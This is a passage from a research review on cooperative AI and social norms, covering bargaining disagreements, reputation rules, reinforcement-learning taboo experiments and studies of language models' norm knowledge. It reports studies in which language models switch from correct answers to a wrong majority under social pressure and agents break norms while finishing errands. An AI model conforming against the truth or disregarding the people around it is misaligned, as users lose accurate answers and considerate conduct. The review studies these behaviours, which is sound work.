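*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when such agents meet. It focuses on bargaining problems, in which the players can cooperate in several ways, each player prefers a different one, and no alternative would make both better off. In the example below, two players each choose plan A or plan B and get nothing unless they choose the same one. The first number in each cell is the first player's payoff.

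| | Second player chooses A | Second player chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| First player chooses A | 10, 2 | 0, 0 |
| First player chooses B | 0, 0 | 5, 5 |

A welfare function is a formula that scores how good an outcome is for the players together. An agent that maximises the sum of the payoffs prefers A, which totals 12 against B's 10. An equaliser, which maximises the smaller payoff, prefers B because the worse-off player gets 5 instead of 2. Each agent would cooperate perfectly with a copy of itself. But when the two meet, the sum-maximiser chooses A, the equaliser chooses B, and both get zero.

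The clash doesn't depend on selfishness. It would still occur if the second player, who gets only 2 under A, wanted to maximise the sum, and the first player, who would give up 10 for 5, wanted equal payoffs. The public goods game is easier in this respect because players who want to cooperate all know that this means contributing.

Tossing a coin would settle a symmetric version of the game, with payoffs of (3, 2) and (2, 3), because both players would average 2.5, which is acceptable under every impartial welfare function. In the original game, a coin toss gives averages of 7.5 and 3.5, which neither the sum-maximiser nor the equaliser considers best. Other principles favour different lotteries. Maximising the product of the payoffs, as the mathematician John Nash proposed, means choosing A one time in three, for averages of about 6.7 and 4. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives each player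 the same fraction of their maximum possible gain, for averages of about 7.3 and 3.6. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) uses these last two principles to show how an outcome one side considers fair can look like exploitation to the other, even when everyone's payoffs are known.

Stastny and colleagues tested the problem in 2021 with small reinforcement learners. One game was a repeated version of the game in the table above, with payoffs of (4, 1) and (2, 2). In another, a red and a blue agent moved around a grid collecting coins. Each could pick up some coins alone, but others only by arriving together, which produced the highest total payoff but favoured one of them. An agent averse to inequality would therefore sometimes let the disadvantaged agent take a coin of its own.

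The researchers compared agents trained together with agents trained separately. In games with one obvious way to cooperate, separately trained agents usually cooperated too. In the bargaining games, separately trained agents did slightly worse than agents trained together if they had the same welfare function, and much worse if they had different ones. Some agents followed a version of tit-for-tat, cooperating until they detected cheating and then punishing it. In the coin game, these agents mistook a partner's attempt at fairness for cheating and punished it.

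### Agents that accept more than one norm

As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues propose a norm-adaptive policy, which can follow different norms depending on what has happened so far. Their version holds a list of acceptable welfare functions and starts with one. If the partner seems to be following a different welfare function, the agent draws again from its list. It punishes only if the partner's behaviour looks like real cheating.

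In the repeated table game, coordination failed only when the two agents' lists had no welfare function in common. Results in the coin game were more mixed. The researchers scored each pair on a scale where 0 means failed cooperation and 1 means the best possible result by at least one of the welfare functions. A sum-maximiser scored 0.12 with an inequality-averse partner and 0.69 with a partner that accepted both principles. Two agents that each accepted both scored 0.91. But when the sum-maximiser and the inequality-averse agent swapped roles, they scored 0.92, so whether a disagreement does damage depends on which player holds which principle.

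In later work on language models, the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that they cooperate surprisingly readily in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-player relative of the public goods game. They have more trouble when two players must agree on one of two options but prefer different ones. Prompting a model to predict the other player's move before choosing its own improved coordination. Practice may also help. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), all the models tested coordinated gradually better over repeated rounds of such a game. However, *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) found that some models did badly against copies of themselves, because two identical agents with the same information have no way to decide which should give way.

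These studies show whether language models converge on the same option, but not whether a model can distinguish a partner who has a different idea of fairness from one who is cheating. Stastny and colleagues suggested training agents to discuss which principle to use, and *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026) explores a similar idea. Its agents adopt opposing ethical frameworks from philosophical texts and deliberate over how to allocate resources when no allocation can satisfy every framework.

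### How others can exploit a flexible agent

An agent that accepts several norms tends to follow whichever one a stubborn partner prefers. In Stastny and colleagues' experiments, an agent that accepted two principles always gave way to a partner that accepted only the inequality-averse one.

This gives developers a reason to make their agents stubborn. Suppose each developer in the example can make their agent either insist on the plan that gives it the higher payoff or accept both plans. If both agents accept both plans, they settle on A or B with equal probability, so their average payoffs are 7.5 and 3.5 (ignoring the rounds they lose before they choose the same plan).

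| | Second insists on B | Second accepts both |
|---|---|---|
| First insists on A | 0, 0 | 10, 2 |
| First accepts both | 5, 5 | 7.5, 3.5 |

If the second agent is flexible, the first developer gets 10 by insisting instead of 7.5. If the first agent is flexible, the second developer gets 5 by insisting instead of 3.5. Mutual flexibility is therefore not an equilibrium. In both stable combinations, one side insists and the other gives way, so the developers face the same bargaining problem they built flexible agents to avoid.

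Stastny and colleagues also prove a limit on what any design can achieve. Suppose the first agent's strategy is part of an equilibrium at A and the second's is part of an equilibrium at B. When they meet, the first can get at most 5, because if any strategy earned more against that opponent, the first player in the equilibrium at B would have a reason to switch to it. By the same reasoning, the second can get at most 2. Either agreement would give the two players more in total. An agent can beat the limit against partners with other principles only by using a strategy that is not part of an equilibrium, and some partner could then take advantage of it.

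*Beating the Pool, Not the Game* (2026) shows how a designer might act on such differences. It describes a negotiating agent that never offers a human less than 37% of the pot but may offer another AI agent as little as 26%. Humans get the higher minimum because they reject lopsided splits even when they lose by doing so. The designers chose these minimums, so the gap does not prove that AI agents accept worse deals, but it does show that a reputation for being accommodating can lower the offers an agent receives.

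A norm-adaptive agent could protect itself by yielding only to partners who sincerely hold a principle, but it would have to recognise them. Stastny and colleagues' agents had an easier task than most real ones, since they knew each other's payoffs and had a fixed list of welfare functions to choose from. Even when the payoffs are known, a first player who insists on A may want the largest total or just its own payoff of 10. Both motives produce the same behaviour as long as that player keeps the better position. The behaviour differs only when the players swap places, because a player who sincerely wants the largest total would still choose A and accept the 2.

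## What language models learn about norms from text

Leibo and colleagues' theory assumes a predictor that has already learned a whole culture. Language models are the obvious candidates because people constantly write about how others behave, especially when they disapprove of it.

After the words "He took a phone call during the funeral, and his aunt", a story is more likely to continue with a glare than with applause. During pretraining, changes to the model that improve this prediction also tend to improve its predictions of how people react to a phone ringing in a theatre. The model can therefore learn which behaviour draws disapproval in which settings without anyone listing the norms.

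Fine-tuning adds a more direct signal. People compare several answers from the model, and developers train it to produce answers like the ones people preferred. This rewards qualities such as tact and helpfulness, but people are judging only answers to users, which are a small part of social life.

### Predicting what Americans find appropriate

Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, measured how much models learn this way. They combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview. Each of 555 Americans had rated 50 of the scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to estimate the average rating for every scenario. Its estimates accounted for 89% of the variation in the averages and were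 off by 0.68 points on average. No participant's ratings were as close to the averages.

The comparison gives the model an advantage, because the participants gave their own opinions while the model predicted an average. If half of a population rates a behaviour 3 and the other half 9, the average is 6, so a model that answers 6 makes no error while every person is 3 points off. Strimling and colleagues reply that a rating of appropriateness is partly an estimate of what others think. A later study, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, removed most of the problem by asking 320 people to estimate the average too. The six models it tested still clearly beat the average person.

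The models' mistakes were less varied than people's. GPT-4.5 estimated the acceptability of reading in church at 2.7, while Americans rated it 6.4, perhaps because they were thinking of hymns and scripture. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also estimated it too low. All four models that Strimling and colleagues tested overestimated how acceptable it is to kiss at the movies, which may reflect how often films and novels show it. Averaging many people's estimates cancels out much of their error, but averaging several models' estimates helps little. A team of agents running on different models could therefore misjudge a situation in the same way, and their agreement would be poor evidence that they were right.

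The authors credit learning from text alone, but OpenAI had also fine-tuned GPT-4.5 on human feedback, so the study can't separate the two sources.

### What one country's average leaves out

An average of 6 could mean that everyone mildly approves or that the population is split between 3 and 9. An agent that acts on the average would do well in the first case and annoy half the people it meets in the second. The American average also doesn't measure the norms of a particular church or office, or of other countries.

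In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026), three members of the same team compared estimates from four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with a survey of more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. The models' estimates varied less than half as much between societies as the survey ratings did. The models were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter about a given behaviour. Their estimates correlated with the survey averages at between 0.23 and 0.33, where 1 is the maximum.

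This is compatible with the strong American result. A model can do well within one country by knowing that laughter suits a party better than a funeral, which is true almost everywhere. Comparing countries requires knowing where people mind a given behaviour more. The models did this best for kissing and flirting, and badly for talking or reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more explicitly about cultural differences in what is vulgar. Prompting in the local language helped only a little. When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave answers closest to those they gave for the United States.

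The survey samples were mostly students and did not represent whole countries. This probably doesn't explain much of the error in GPT-5's estimates, because asking it specifically about students barely improved them.

### How models judge people who refuse to help

Norms of cooperation also depend on how people judge one another. In indirect reciprocity, a person who helps a stranger gains a good reputation, and others who know of it help that person later. Researchers study this with the donation game, in which a donor can give up something, say 1 point, so that a recipient gains more, say 5 points. Everyone gains when everyone helps, but each donor keeps 1 point by refusing. Refusing stops being profitable if it damages the donor's reputation enough to lose them future help.

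A group therefore needs a rule for assigning reputations. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) simulated 100 people who could always help, never help, or help only those with a good reputation. People tended to copy strategies that earned more. The table shows how often donors helped under four rules when helping lowered the donor's payoff by 1 and raised the recipient's by 5. Under all four, donors get a good reputation for helping someone with a good reputation and a bad one for refusing, so the rules differ only when the recipient has a bad reputation.

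| Rule | Donor helps someone in bad standing | Donor refuses someone in bad standing | How often donors help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | Bad | Good | 96% |
| Simple standing | Good | Good | 75% |
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | 51% |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | 24% |

Under image scoring, a donor's reputation depends only on whether they helped. Anyone who refuses to help a known free-rider loses their good reputation, so people have a reason to leave punishment to others. Under simple standing, donors can refuse to help free-riders without losing their good reputation. Stern judging also allows this, but donors who keep helping free-riders get a bad reputation. Under shunning, donors who meet someone with a bad reputation get one themselves whether or not they help, so bad reputations spread.

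To find out which rules language models use, Pires and colleagues gave 21 of them 43,200 short descriptions of a donor helping or refusing to help a recipient. The descriptions varied the recipient's reputation, the names and the kind of help, and the model had to call the donor good or bad. When the recipient was in good standing, all the models except the small Llama 2 7B broadly agreed on how to judge the donor. When the recipient was in bad standing, most models approved of helping but disagreed about refusing, which put them between image scoring and simple standing. Newer and larger models mostly leaned towards simple standing. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging.

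The researchers then put the models' judgments into the simulation. Most models' judgments sustained cooperation in roughly 50% to 75% of encounters. Llama 3.3 70B's sustained the most, but only when everyone shared the same view of each person's reputation. When people kept separate opinions, cooperation under its judgments fell almost to zero. If Ann refuses to help Ben, for example, stern judging makes an observer who thinks badly of Ben approve of Ann, and one who thinks well of him condemn her, so the two observers then disagree about Ann too. Claude 3.5 Haiku's judgments, which were close to image scoring, sustained only moderate cooperation, but it held up much better when opinions differed.

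The best rule therefore depends on how information travels in the group, and a model's usual judgments may suit one group and harm another. Instructions do not necessarily solve this. Models told to maximise cooperation moved towards image scoring, which does worse than simple standing when reputations are public. The simulation also shows only what a model's judgments could support if everybody adopted them, and real people may well ignore them.

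Public goods games add a complication, because a contributor cannot exclude one free-rider from the benefit. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, found that under all the most robust rules for three players, a player in good standing contributes if both others are in good standing and withholds if exactly one is not. With more information about reputations, the language models they tested moved towards punishing by withholding, but did not follow the full rule.

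### Keeping to norms with errands to run

Rating a scenario or judging a stranger is easier than following norms while doing another task. *LIVECULTUREBENCH* (Pham, Qu and colleagues, 2026) placed language-model agents in a simulated town of 1,000 residents, whose ages, jobs and nationalities followed census figures for Melbourne. In each run, an agent playing one resident had errands to finish between 7:00 and 22:00. Another language model checked each of the agent's actions against norms for the location and the resident's nationality, such as not speaking loudly in a hospital waiting room. The agent's instructions did not list the norms, and the other residents had instructions to tempt it into breaking them.

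Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, but its score for following norms fell from 0.76 when the other residents came from one culture to 0.51 when they came from seven. Its score for finishing errands fell less, from 0.95 to 0.85. Ministral 3 14B scored 0.88 for errands and only 0.40 for norms, even among residents from a single culture.

Pham and colleagues conclude that agents often put their tasks ahead of cultural appropriateness. But the agents may not have known the norms, since nobody told them. The drop in mixed company is also hard to interpret, because the checker always applied the norms of the agent's assigned nationality, so an agent that adjusted to foreign neighbours could lose points for it. The checker agreed fairly well with human annotators, catching about nine in ten of the violations they had marked. Still, the results show that a model that knows a lot about norms can break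 many of them over a day of ordinary errands.

### Conformity with nobody to enforce it

In psychologist Solomon Asch's 1950s experiments, participants judged the length of lines after hearing several actors agree on an obviously wrong answer. They gave the actors' answer in about 32% of these trials, according to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026).

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Conformity in Large Language Models*, adapted the experiment for four families of small language models. They took factual questions that a model had answered correctly on its own and asked them again after listing earlier "participants" who all gave the same wrong answer. One model correctly named Peterhouse as the oldest college in Cambridge, but switched to King's College when the others had chosen it. Models conformed more when the majority was larger and when they had been less confident in their original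 answer. If the participants gave a mixture of wrong answers, adding more participants made little difference. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, report that newer models also conform.

A model might conform because it treats the other answers as evidence, which is often sensible. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models also conform under social pressure, using a question with no correct answer. Each model voted on whether to display an apple or a banana in a room. The prompt told the model that it privately preferred one fruit and that the colleagues it had asked preferred the other. Four of six models were more likely to switch to their colleagues' choice when the ballot was named instead of secret. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to the named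 ballot, but switched much more often if the vote would count in its performance review. The sixth model, Llama 3.1 8B, did not respond to any kind of pressure.

No colleague existed, and no review would take place. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) calls this kind of behaviour an emulated regularity. People helped maintain conformity through approval and disapproval, and they wrote about the experience. A model trained on that writing reproduces the behaviour, but the agents showing it have never enforced it on one another. A child who copies a custom that nobody enforces any more differs from these agents because the child belongs to the community that once upheld the custom and could do so again.

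Anagnou and Salge also argue that these models have an emulated stake, meaning they act as though acceptance by the group mattered to them. Zhu's results suggest that this stake comes largely from pretraining, since fine-tuning the models to follow instructions reduced conformity. A real norm could develop from the stake if other agents could reward or punish the model and it changed its behaviour in response. The stake could also make an agent agree with a mistaken majority that has no power over it.

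One could object that fine-tuning is already social enforcement, because people reward the answers they like, and Anagnou and Salge accept that it is enforcement of a particular kind. A trainer who gives a dog a treat for sitting relies on something the dog already wants, whereas in fine-tuning the developer also creates the preference by designing the reward. More importantly, the reward stops when training ends. The model may stay polite afterwards, but the group it joins did not produce that politeness and may not be helping to maintain it.

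The second part of the reply is the stronger one. Developers do retrain models after complaints, but this form of continuing enforcement is slow and comes from outside the group. If an office starts to expect bluntness, its members cannot rely on last year's fine-tuning to make the agent blunt. They have to influence the agent through what they say and do now.

### A rule that nobody has written down

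There is strong evidence that language models know many widely shared norms, particularly for everyday behaviour in the United States. This knowledge gives a model a good first guess in a new setting, but the local norm may differ. Suppose a model joins the office where a cleaner washes the cups. From its training, it gives a 95% probability to "wash your own cup" and 5% to "leave it for the cleaner". If people leave their cups 90% of the time under the cleaner rule and 10% of the time under the other, seeing one person leave a cup raises the probability of the cleaner rule to about 32%. Seeing a second person do so raises it to about 81%. General knowledge makes learning quick here because the model gave the correct rule some probability from the start.

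The experiments on appropriateness ratings cannot show whether a model would make this revision, because they asked it about a scenario without giving it a group to observe. A more arbitrary rule would be even harder to learn. If nobody in the office may use a blue mug on Thursdays, a model that has never considered such a rule gives it no probability, and that won't change however many Thursdays without blue mugs it observes. GPT-5.6 Sol's difficulty with the arbitrary norms in NormGym is consistent with this. To consider the blue-mug rule, a model would probably need a more direct clue, such as a colleague frowning when it reaches for the mug.

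## Learning a norm from sanctions

An agent trained by reinforcement learning has to find out by trial and error which of its actions other agents punish. People can learn a lot from a colleague's frown because they already know what frowns mean, but the agent at first cannot tell a punishment from any other loss.

### From a punished action to an avoided one

Suppose an agent eats a pink berry and receives a reward of 4 points, but another agent then punishes it with a loss of 35 points, for a net result of −31. A simple learner estimates the value of each action in each situation and, after every attempt, moves that estimate part of the way towards the result. If the estimate for eating pink berries starts at 4 and moves a tenth of the way each time, one punished meal lowers it to 0.5 and a second lowers it to −2.65. The agent then mostly avoids pink berries because it expects to lose points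 by eating them, without any knowledge that a rule exists or that anyone disapproves.

Learning takes longer when punishment is uncertain. With these payoffs, eating the berry loses points on average if the chance of punishment is above 4/35, or about 11%. If the chance is 20%, each meal loses 3 points on average, but about a third of agents would eat their first five meals without being punished. An agent that rarely breaks the rule also gets few chances to learn about it.

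Delay makes the problem worse. If the loss comes 100 steps after the meal, the agent may have eaten twenty other berries in the meantime, and any of them could have caused it. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Most learners also give less weight to later rewards. If each step of delay reduces the weight by 1%, a loss 100 steps away counts for 37% of its size.

The other agents are learning too. At first they act almost at random and are no more likely to punish agents that ate pink berries than agents that didn't, so an agent can't learn anything about berries from being punished. It can learn from punishment only after the others have learned to punish violators in particular.

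### A taboo on a poisonous berry

*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated world with all of these difficulties. Eight agents at a time, drawn from a population of 12, foraged for 1,000 steps among berries of 24 colours. Each agent had its own neural network, saw only the pixels around it, and could move, turn or fire a punishing beam. A berry was worth 4 points, but pink berries were poisonous. Starting 100 steps after eating one, an agent got only 1 point per berry. No agent could see who was poisoned.

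In some versions of the world, eating certain berries was taboo. An agent that ate one was marked with a colour that only the other agents could see. Hitting a marked agent with the beam earned points and removed the mark.

| Event | Agent that fires | Agent that is hit | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting an unmarked agent | −20 | −35 | −55 |
| Hitting a marked agent | +15 | −35 | −20 |

Punishing a violator was therefore worth the trouble if it took less time than eating about four berries.

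The researchers compared three conditions: no taboo, a taboo on the poisonous berry, and a taboo on both that berry and a harmless one. Without a taboo, agents never learned to avoid the poisonous berry. They trained on stretches of 100 steps, so eating the berry and being harmed by it would rarely have fallen within the same stretch. With the taboo on the poisonous berry, punishment came much sooner after eating than the harm did, and the time agents spent poisoned soon fell.

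After the initial learning, groups with this taboo also earned more than groups without one, even counting the losses from punishment. This is possible because punishing a violator lowers the group's total by 20 points, while poison takes 3 points off every later berry. Preventing one poisoning makes up for one punishment after seven berries.

Adding the pointless taboo raised earnings further, but only for part of the training. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten equal periods and compared 15 populations in each of the two taboo conditions. Populations with both taboos earned significantly more in the fourth, fifth and sixth periods. Only the differences in the fourth and fifth remained significant after correction for the ten comparisons.

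### Enforcement came before compliance

The agents first learned to stop hitting unmarked agents, which wasted points. They then hit marked agents more often as they got better at chasing and aiming. They started eating fewer taboo berries only after that, because agents could not learn to comply until others had learned to enforce the norm. Punishments then declined because there were fewer violators to punish.

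Differences between populations fit this sequence. Among populations with only the useful taboo, those that punished more in the first fifth of training spent less time poisoned in the second fifth (a correlation of −0.79). With both taboos, the correlation was only −0.39 and may have been due to chance. Agents in a group constantly influence one another, so neither correlation shows that punishment reduced poisoning.

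To test what individual agents had learned, Köster and colleagues took copies from different stages of training and put each one in a room containing only a berry or a marked agent. Agents trained with a taboo on the pink berry avoided it even though nobody was there to punish them. Those trained with both taboos avoided it more and were quicker to punish a marked agent. The avoidance resembles normative compliance, which means following a norm even where a violation would probably go unpunished. But the agents could not learn during the test, so they had no way to discover that they would no longer be punished.

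### Why a pointless taboo helped

Chasing and hitting a marked agent takes the same skill whichever berry it ate, but agents must learn to avoid each taboo colour separately. The harmless taboo berry gave agents more violators to practise punishing. If untrained agents ate all 24 colours equally often, adding this second taboo would double the share of meals that broke one, from one in 24 to one in 12. As agents became better at punishing, they made it easier for others to learn to avoid the poison. In the 2018 model by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, silly rules instead helped members estimate how many punishers their group had.

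In an earlier version of the study, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) tested when the extra taboo helps by varying the number of players, the number of berry colours and the delay before the poison took effect. The benefit tended to be larger when more colours or a longer delay made the poison harder to identify. It also tended to grow with the number of players, perhaps because agents in a crowded world see more violations and don't have to travel as far to punish them. None of these trends was steady, and the benefit was largest with eight players. The extra taboo also seemed to make enforcement more stable. Some populations with only the useful taboo went back to hitting unmarked agents, but none with both taboos did.

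A silly rule would probably help less where agents already know how to enforce rules. Even in the simulation, the extra taboo kept reducing poisonings late in training but no longer raised earnings. A language-model agent that can already write a polite complaint may need little practice at enforcement. The benefit also depends on violations of the silly rule and the important rule looking alike and calling for the same response. For example, learning to notice an unusual hat does little to help an agent detect that someone has quietly stopped paying their dues.

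The experiment has two larger limits as evidence about cooperative norms. First, the researchers chose the taboos and rewarded agents for enforcing them, so the experiment doesn't show that agents would develop third-party punishment by themselves. Second, berries were plentiful and the poison harmed only the agent that ate it, so the taboo protected agents from their own mistakes. A norm against free-riding instead requires agents to give up something for others.

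### Learning what the group punishes

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (2021, final version 2023), Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues removed the second limit and part of the first. Their agents faced collective action problems and had to work out for themselves what their group disapproved of, although the researchers still rewarded them for punishing behavior the group disapproved of.

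The method assumes a public record of sanctions that every agent can read in full. Whenever one agent has another within range of its beam, the record stores what the first agent saw and whether it fired. Firing counts as disapproval and holding fire as approval.

Each agent has two neural networks. The first is a classifier, which takes a single image of what a potential punisher saw and outputs the probability that the punisher would fire. In training, its error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If it gives a 90% probability to firing, its error is about 0.1 when the punisher fires and 2.3 when it doesn't. Agents fire far less often than they don't, so training averages the errors for each outcome separately to give the two outcomes equal weight.

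The second network, the agent's policy, receives the agent's own view and the classifier's prediction and outputs an action. It learns from the points in the game plus an extra reward for punishing in line with the classifier. In one of the two games, the extra reward was as follows:

| | Classifier predicts disapproval | Classifier predicts approval |
|---|---|---|
| Agent fires | +0.2 | −0.4 |
| Agent holds fire | 0 | 0 |

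Agents learn to enforce the norm from the extra reward and to comply with it from being punished. The extra reward also gives them a built-in motive to punish, which a purely self-interested agent lacks.

The method was tested in two games. In the first, 16 agents could replant 384 berry patches in red, green or blue. Berries of a colour grew faster the more of that colour there was, so everyone gained from planting a single colour. But half the agents got twice as many points from red berries as from the others, and the other half got twice as many from green. Planting also took time away from eating, so agents had an incentive to free-ride. In the second game, apples grew faster when agents cleaned up mainly one of two kinds of pollution, so they had to agree on which kind and share the work. In both games, an agent took on the colour of its latest work and could turn grey if it ate without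 working, which made free-riders easy to spot.

In both games, groups with the classifier coordinated better and earned more than groups of ordinary reinforcement learners. In the berry game, the most common colour eventually covered more than half of the patches on average. Groups with the classifier punished about as often as the ordinary learners in the berry game and more often in the pollution game, so the gain must have come from punishing different behaviour.

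Vinitsky and colleagues also tested variations of the method in the pollution game. Agents that learned only from sanctions they had seen themselves did better than ordinary learners but worse than agents with the public record. This matters for real groups, where much disapproval is private. When the classifier kept learning throughout training, earnings rose early and then fell sharply. They suggest that once a norm works, nobody breaks it, so the classifier gets no new examples of violations and stops recognizing them. It may also have learned from stray hits to label cooperation as punishable. In the main experiments, they therefore froze the classifier after 50 or 100 million steps, depending on the game. This avoids both problems, but it also prevents agents from learning a new norm if the group adopts one.

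### How a group can settle on a norm nobody wants

This method can lock a group into a bad norm. In some runs of the berry game, the agents settled on blue, which none of them preferred to red or green.

This happens partly because the classifier's training gives hits and non-hits equal weight, so it predicts disapproval of anything that appears more often among the hits. Suppose that, by chance, agents that plant red are the target in 55% of early hits and in 50% of the cases where the other agent did not fire. An ideal classifier would then give a probability of 0.55/(0.55 + 0.50), or 52%, that an agent will fire at a red planter. This is just over the threshold of 50%, so every agent now earns the full bonus for hitting red planters. More agents then do so, and the new entries in the record raise the classifier's estimate further.

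The payoffs can then keep the rule in place. According to the game's growth formula, a field of one colour produces berries about three times as fast as a field split evenly between three colours. A berry is worth 1 point on average in an all-blue field, 1.5 in an all-red or all-green field, and about 1.3 in a mixed field. Ignoring limits on how fast agents can eat and berries can regrow, the group would earn about 2.3 times as much from a blue field as from a mixed one, and about 3.4 times as much from a red or green one. Blue is therefore much better than no norm, and an agent that plants red alone risks being hit, while its patch will hardly ever regrow. Later in training, the blue fields drifted slightly away from blue, possibly because no agent preferred that colour.

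Vinitsky and colleagues accept that there may be games where their method would select only harmful or deeply unfair norms. The classifier's input adds to this risk because it is a single image, so the classifier can learn a norm only if violations leave a visible trace. It could not learn "give half of your catch" if the image didn't show the catch, but it could easily learn to disapprove of agents with a certain appearance.

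Researchers have since taken this work in two directions. In NormGym, Li and colleagues still treat a norm as a public classification backed by sanctions, but they have a single newcomer learn it from an established group. Their 50 norms cover where agents may go, how and when they may act, how they should behave around others, and who gets a contested resource.

*The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) offers a theory of which norms can last, partly to connect experiments like these with evolutionary game theory. In this theory, a norm prescribes what an agent should do when it sees a signal and describes what others will do. The norm is consistent if following it is the best response to others who follow it.

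Puelma Touzel's main example is two cars at a crossing with traffic lights. Suppose each driver gets 3 if both stop and 0 if they crash. If only one goes, that driver gets 4 and the other gets 1. If the lights never show green to both, obeying a red light is worthwhile only if both drivers see red at most a third of the time. Above that, a driver who sees red does better by going, because the other has probably stopped too. The theory includes no sanctions, so it covers only norms that signals and payoffs can sustain on their own.

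### Reputation as a delayed sanction

A bad reputation works as a delayed sanction, because the refusals it causes come later. A reinforcement learner therefore has to connect a refusal with something it did earlier.

*Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity* (Smit and Santos, 2024) studied 50 independent learners playing the donation game. Each agent estimated the value of helping and of refusing separately by the recipient's standing (good or bad) and group (its own or the other). When an agent was helped or refused help, it attributed the result to its own most recent act as a donor.

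Suppose that helping lowers the donor's payoff by 1 and raises the recipient's by 5, and that an agent's estimate for each action starts at zero and moves a tenth of the way toward each payoff it receives. An agent that helps lowers its estimate for helping to −0.1. If the next donor it meets helps it in return, the estimate rises to 0.41. If the agent refuses and the next donor refuses it, its estimate for refusing stays at zero, so helping looks better. But if that donor helps anyway, the estimate for refusing rises to 0.5, so refusing looks better. As with the berries, agents learn to cooperate only if others already respond to what they do.

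In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) worked out when such learning can sustain cooperation. In their simplest case, which uses image scoring, agents always refuse to help those they know to have a bad reputation. Helping those in good standing is stable if γq > c/b, where γ is the weight an agent gives to a reward one step later, q is the chance that a partner can see the agent's reputation, c is the cost of helping and b is the benefit. With c = 1, b = 5 and γ = 0.9, q has to be above 22%. If the response came ten steps later instead of one, by the same reasoning γ would become γ¹⁰, or about 0.35, and q would have to be above 57%. A slow sanction can therefore work, but more partners have to know about the violation.

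Geng and colleagues also found that learners can appear to cooperate in one-off games where refusing always earns a higher reward. The learners had tried refusing too rarely to estimate its value correctly, and the apparent cooperation disappeared once they explored more. A high rate of helping is therefore weak evidence of a norm unless the agents have also tried refusing often enough.

Agents can also learn less well from reputation than from repeated contact. In experiments with three agents in *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026), agents could learn from reputation alone, but results were up to 21 percentage points worse than when the same partners met repeatedly. Part of the gap may be because agents relying on reputation had fewer interactions to learn from.

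### Reputation rules that treat groups differently

Smit and Santos asked what happens when the rule for assigning reputations depends on group membership. For example, refusing to help someone in good standing might damage a donor's reputation only if the recipient belongs to the donor's own group. An agent that correctly learned this unfair norm from the resulting sanctions would have good reason to help its own group and refuse outsiders.

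In their model, 90% of agents belonged to a majority group and 10% to a minority. Before any learning, the researchers calculated which combinations of rules and strategies were stable. The minority could not sustain cooperation even among its own members when the majority refused everyone, but the majority could still sustain cooperation when the minority refused everyone.

A rough calculation suggests why. An agent's reputation lasts until it next acts as a donor, and it is a recipient about once in that time. If only minority members help, a minority member with a good reputation has about a 10% chance of having another minority member as its donor then. Helping a fellow member therefore brings back about 0.5 points on average, less than the 1 point the donor gives up. If only majority members help, a majority member gets back about 4.5 points on average.

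The rule alone does not show how fair the outcome will be. Some unfair rules led to stable outcomes in which majority members helped only one another and the minority helped nobody. Rules that ignored group membership produced similar payoffs for both groups, but sometimes because hardly anyone cooperated. Some unfair rules could also sustain fair and widespread cooperation, as long as the agents ignored group membership when deciding whom to help.

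The learning agents did not reliably reach fair cooperation under some rules that were stable in the calculation, even when help was worth ten times what the helper gave up. Stern judging, which also counts helping people in bad standing as bad, worked almost as well as predicted. When help was worth less, success under this rule depended heavily on how many agents started out helping those in good standing.

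Smit and Santos fixed the rule in advance. Pires, Chiva Gil and Santos (2026) trained a central agent to choose it in a successor study that is still in progress, *Learning social norms of cooperation under limited observability*. The agent governed 100 simulated members, who used the same three strategies as in the study of language models' judgments. At each step, the agent saw a sample of interactions and picked one of 16 rules for judging donors. Its reward was the resulting level of cooperation.

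The central agent could sustain cooperation from only a few starting mixtures of strategies when it saw one interaction per step. When it saw 1,000, it succeeded from many more and adjusted its rule more closely to the population. But the extra information made no difference when nearly everyone either always helped or never helped. Hardly anyone in those populations used reputations to decide whom to help, so changing how people earned them had little effect.

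This population had no separate groups, so the study cannot show whether the central agent would have chosen a fair rule. The agent's reward depended only on how much members cooperated. If the population had included a small minority, a rule that left the minority out might have scored almost as well as one that included everyone.

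## Inferring a norm from what others do

The foraging agents learned the taboo on poisonous berries by breaking it and being punished. A newcomer to a workplace can often avoid learning this way, because other people's behaviour gives some evidence of the rules.

*Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (Tan and Ong, 2019) gives the example of a visitor to a foreign cafeteria. One diner carries a tray to a rack at the far end of the room. Perhaps this person likes returning trays, or perhaps everyone is supposed to do it. A second diner leaves a tray on the table, which makes a norm less likely. A third then scolds the second, which makes it more likely again.

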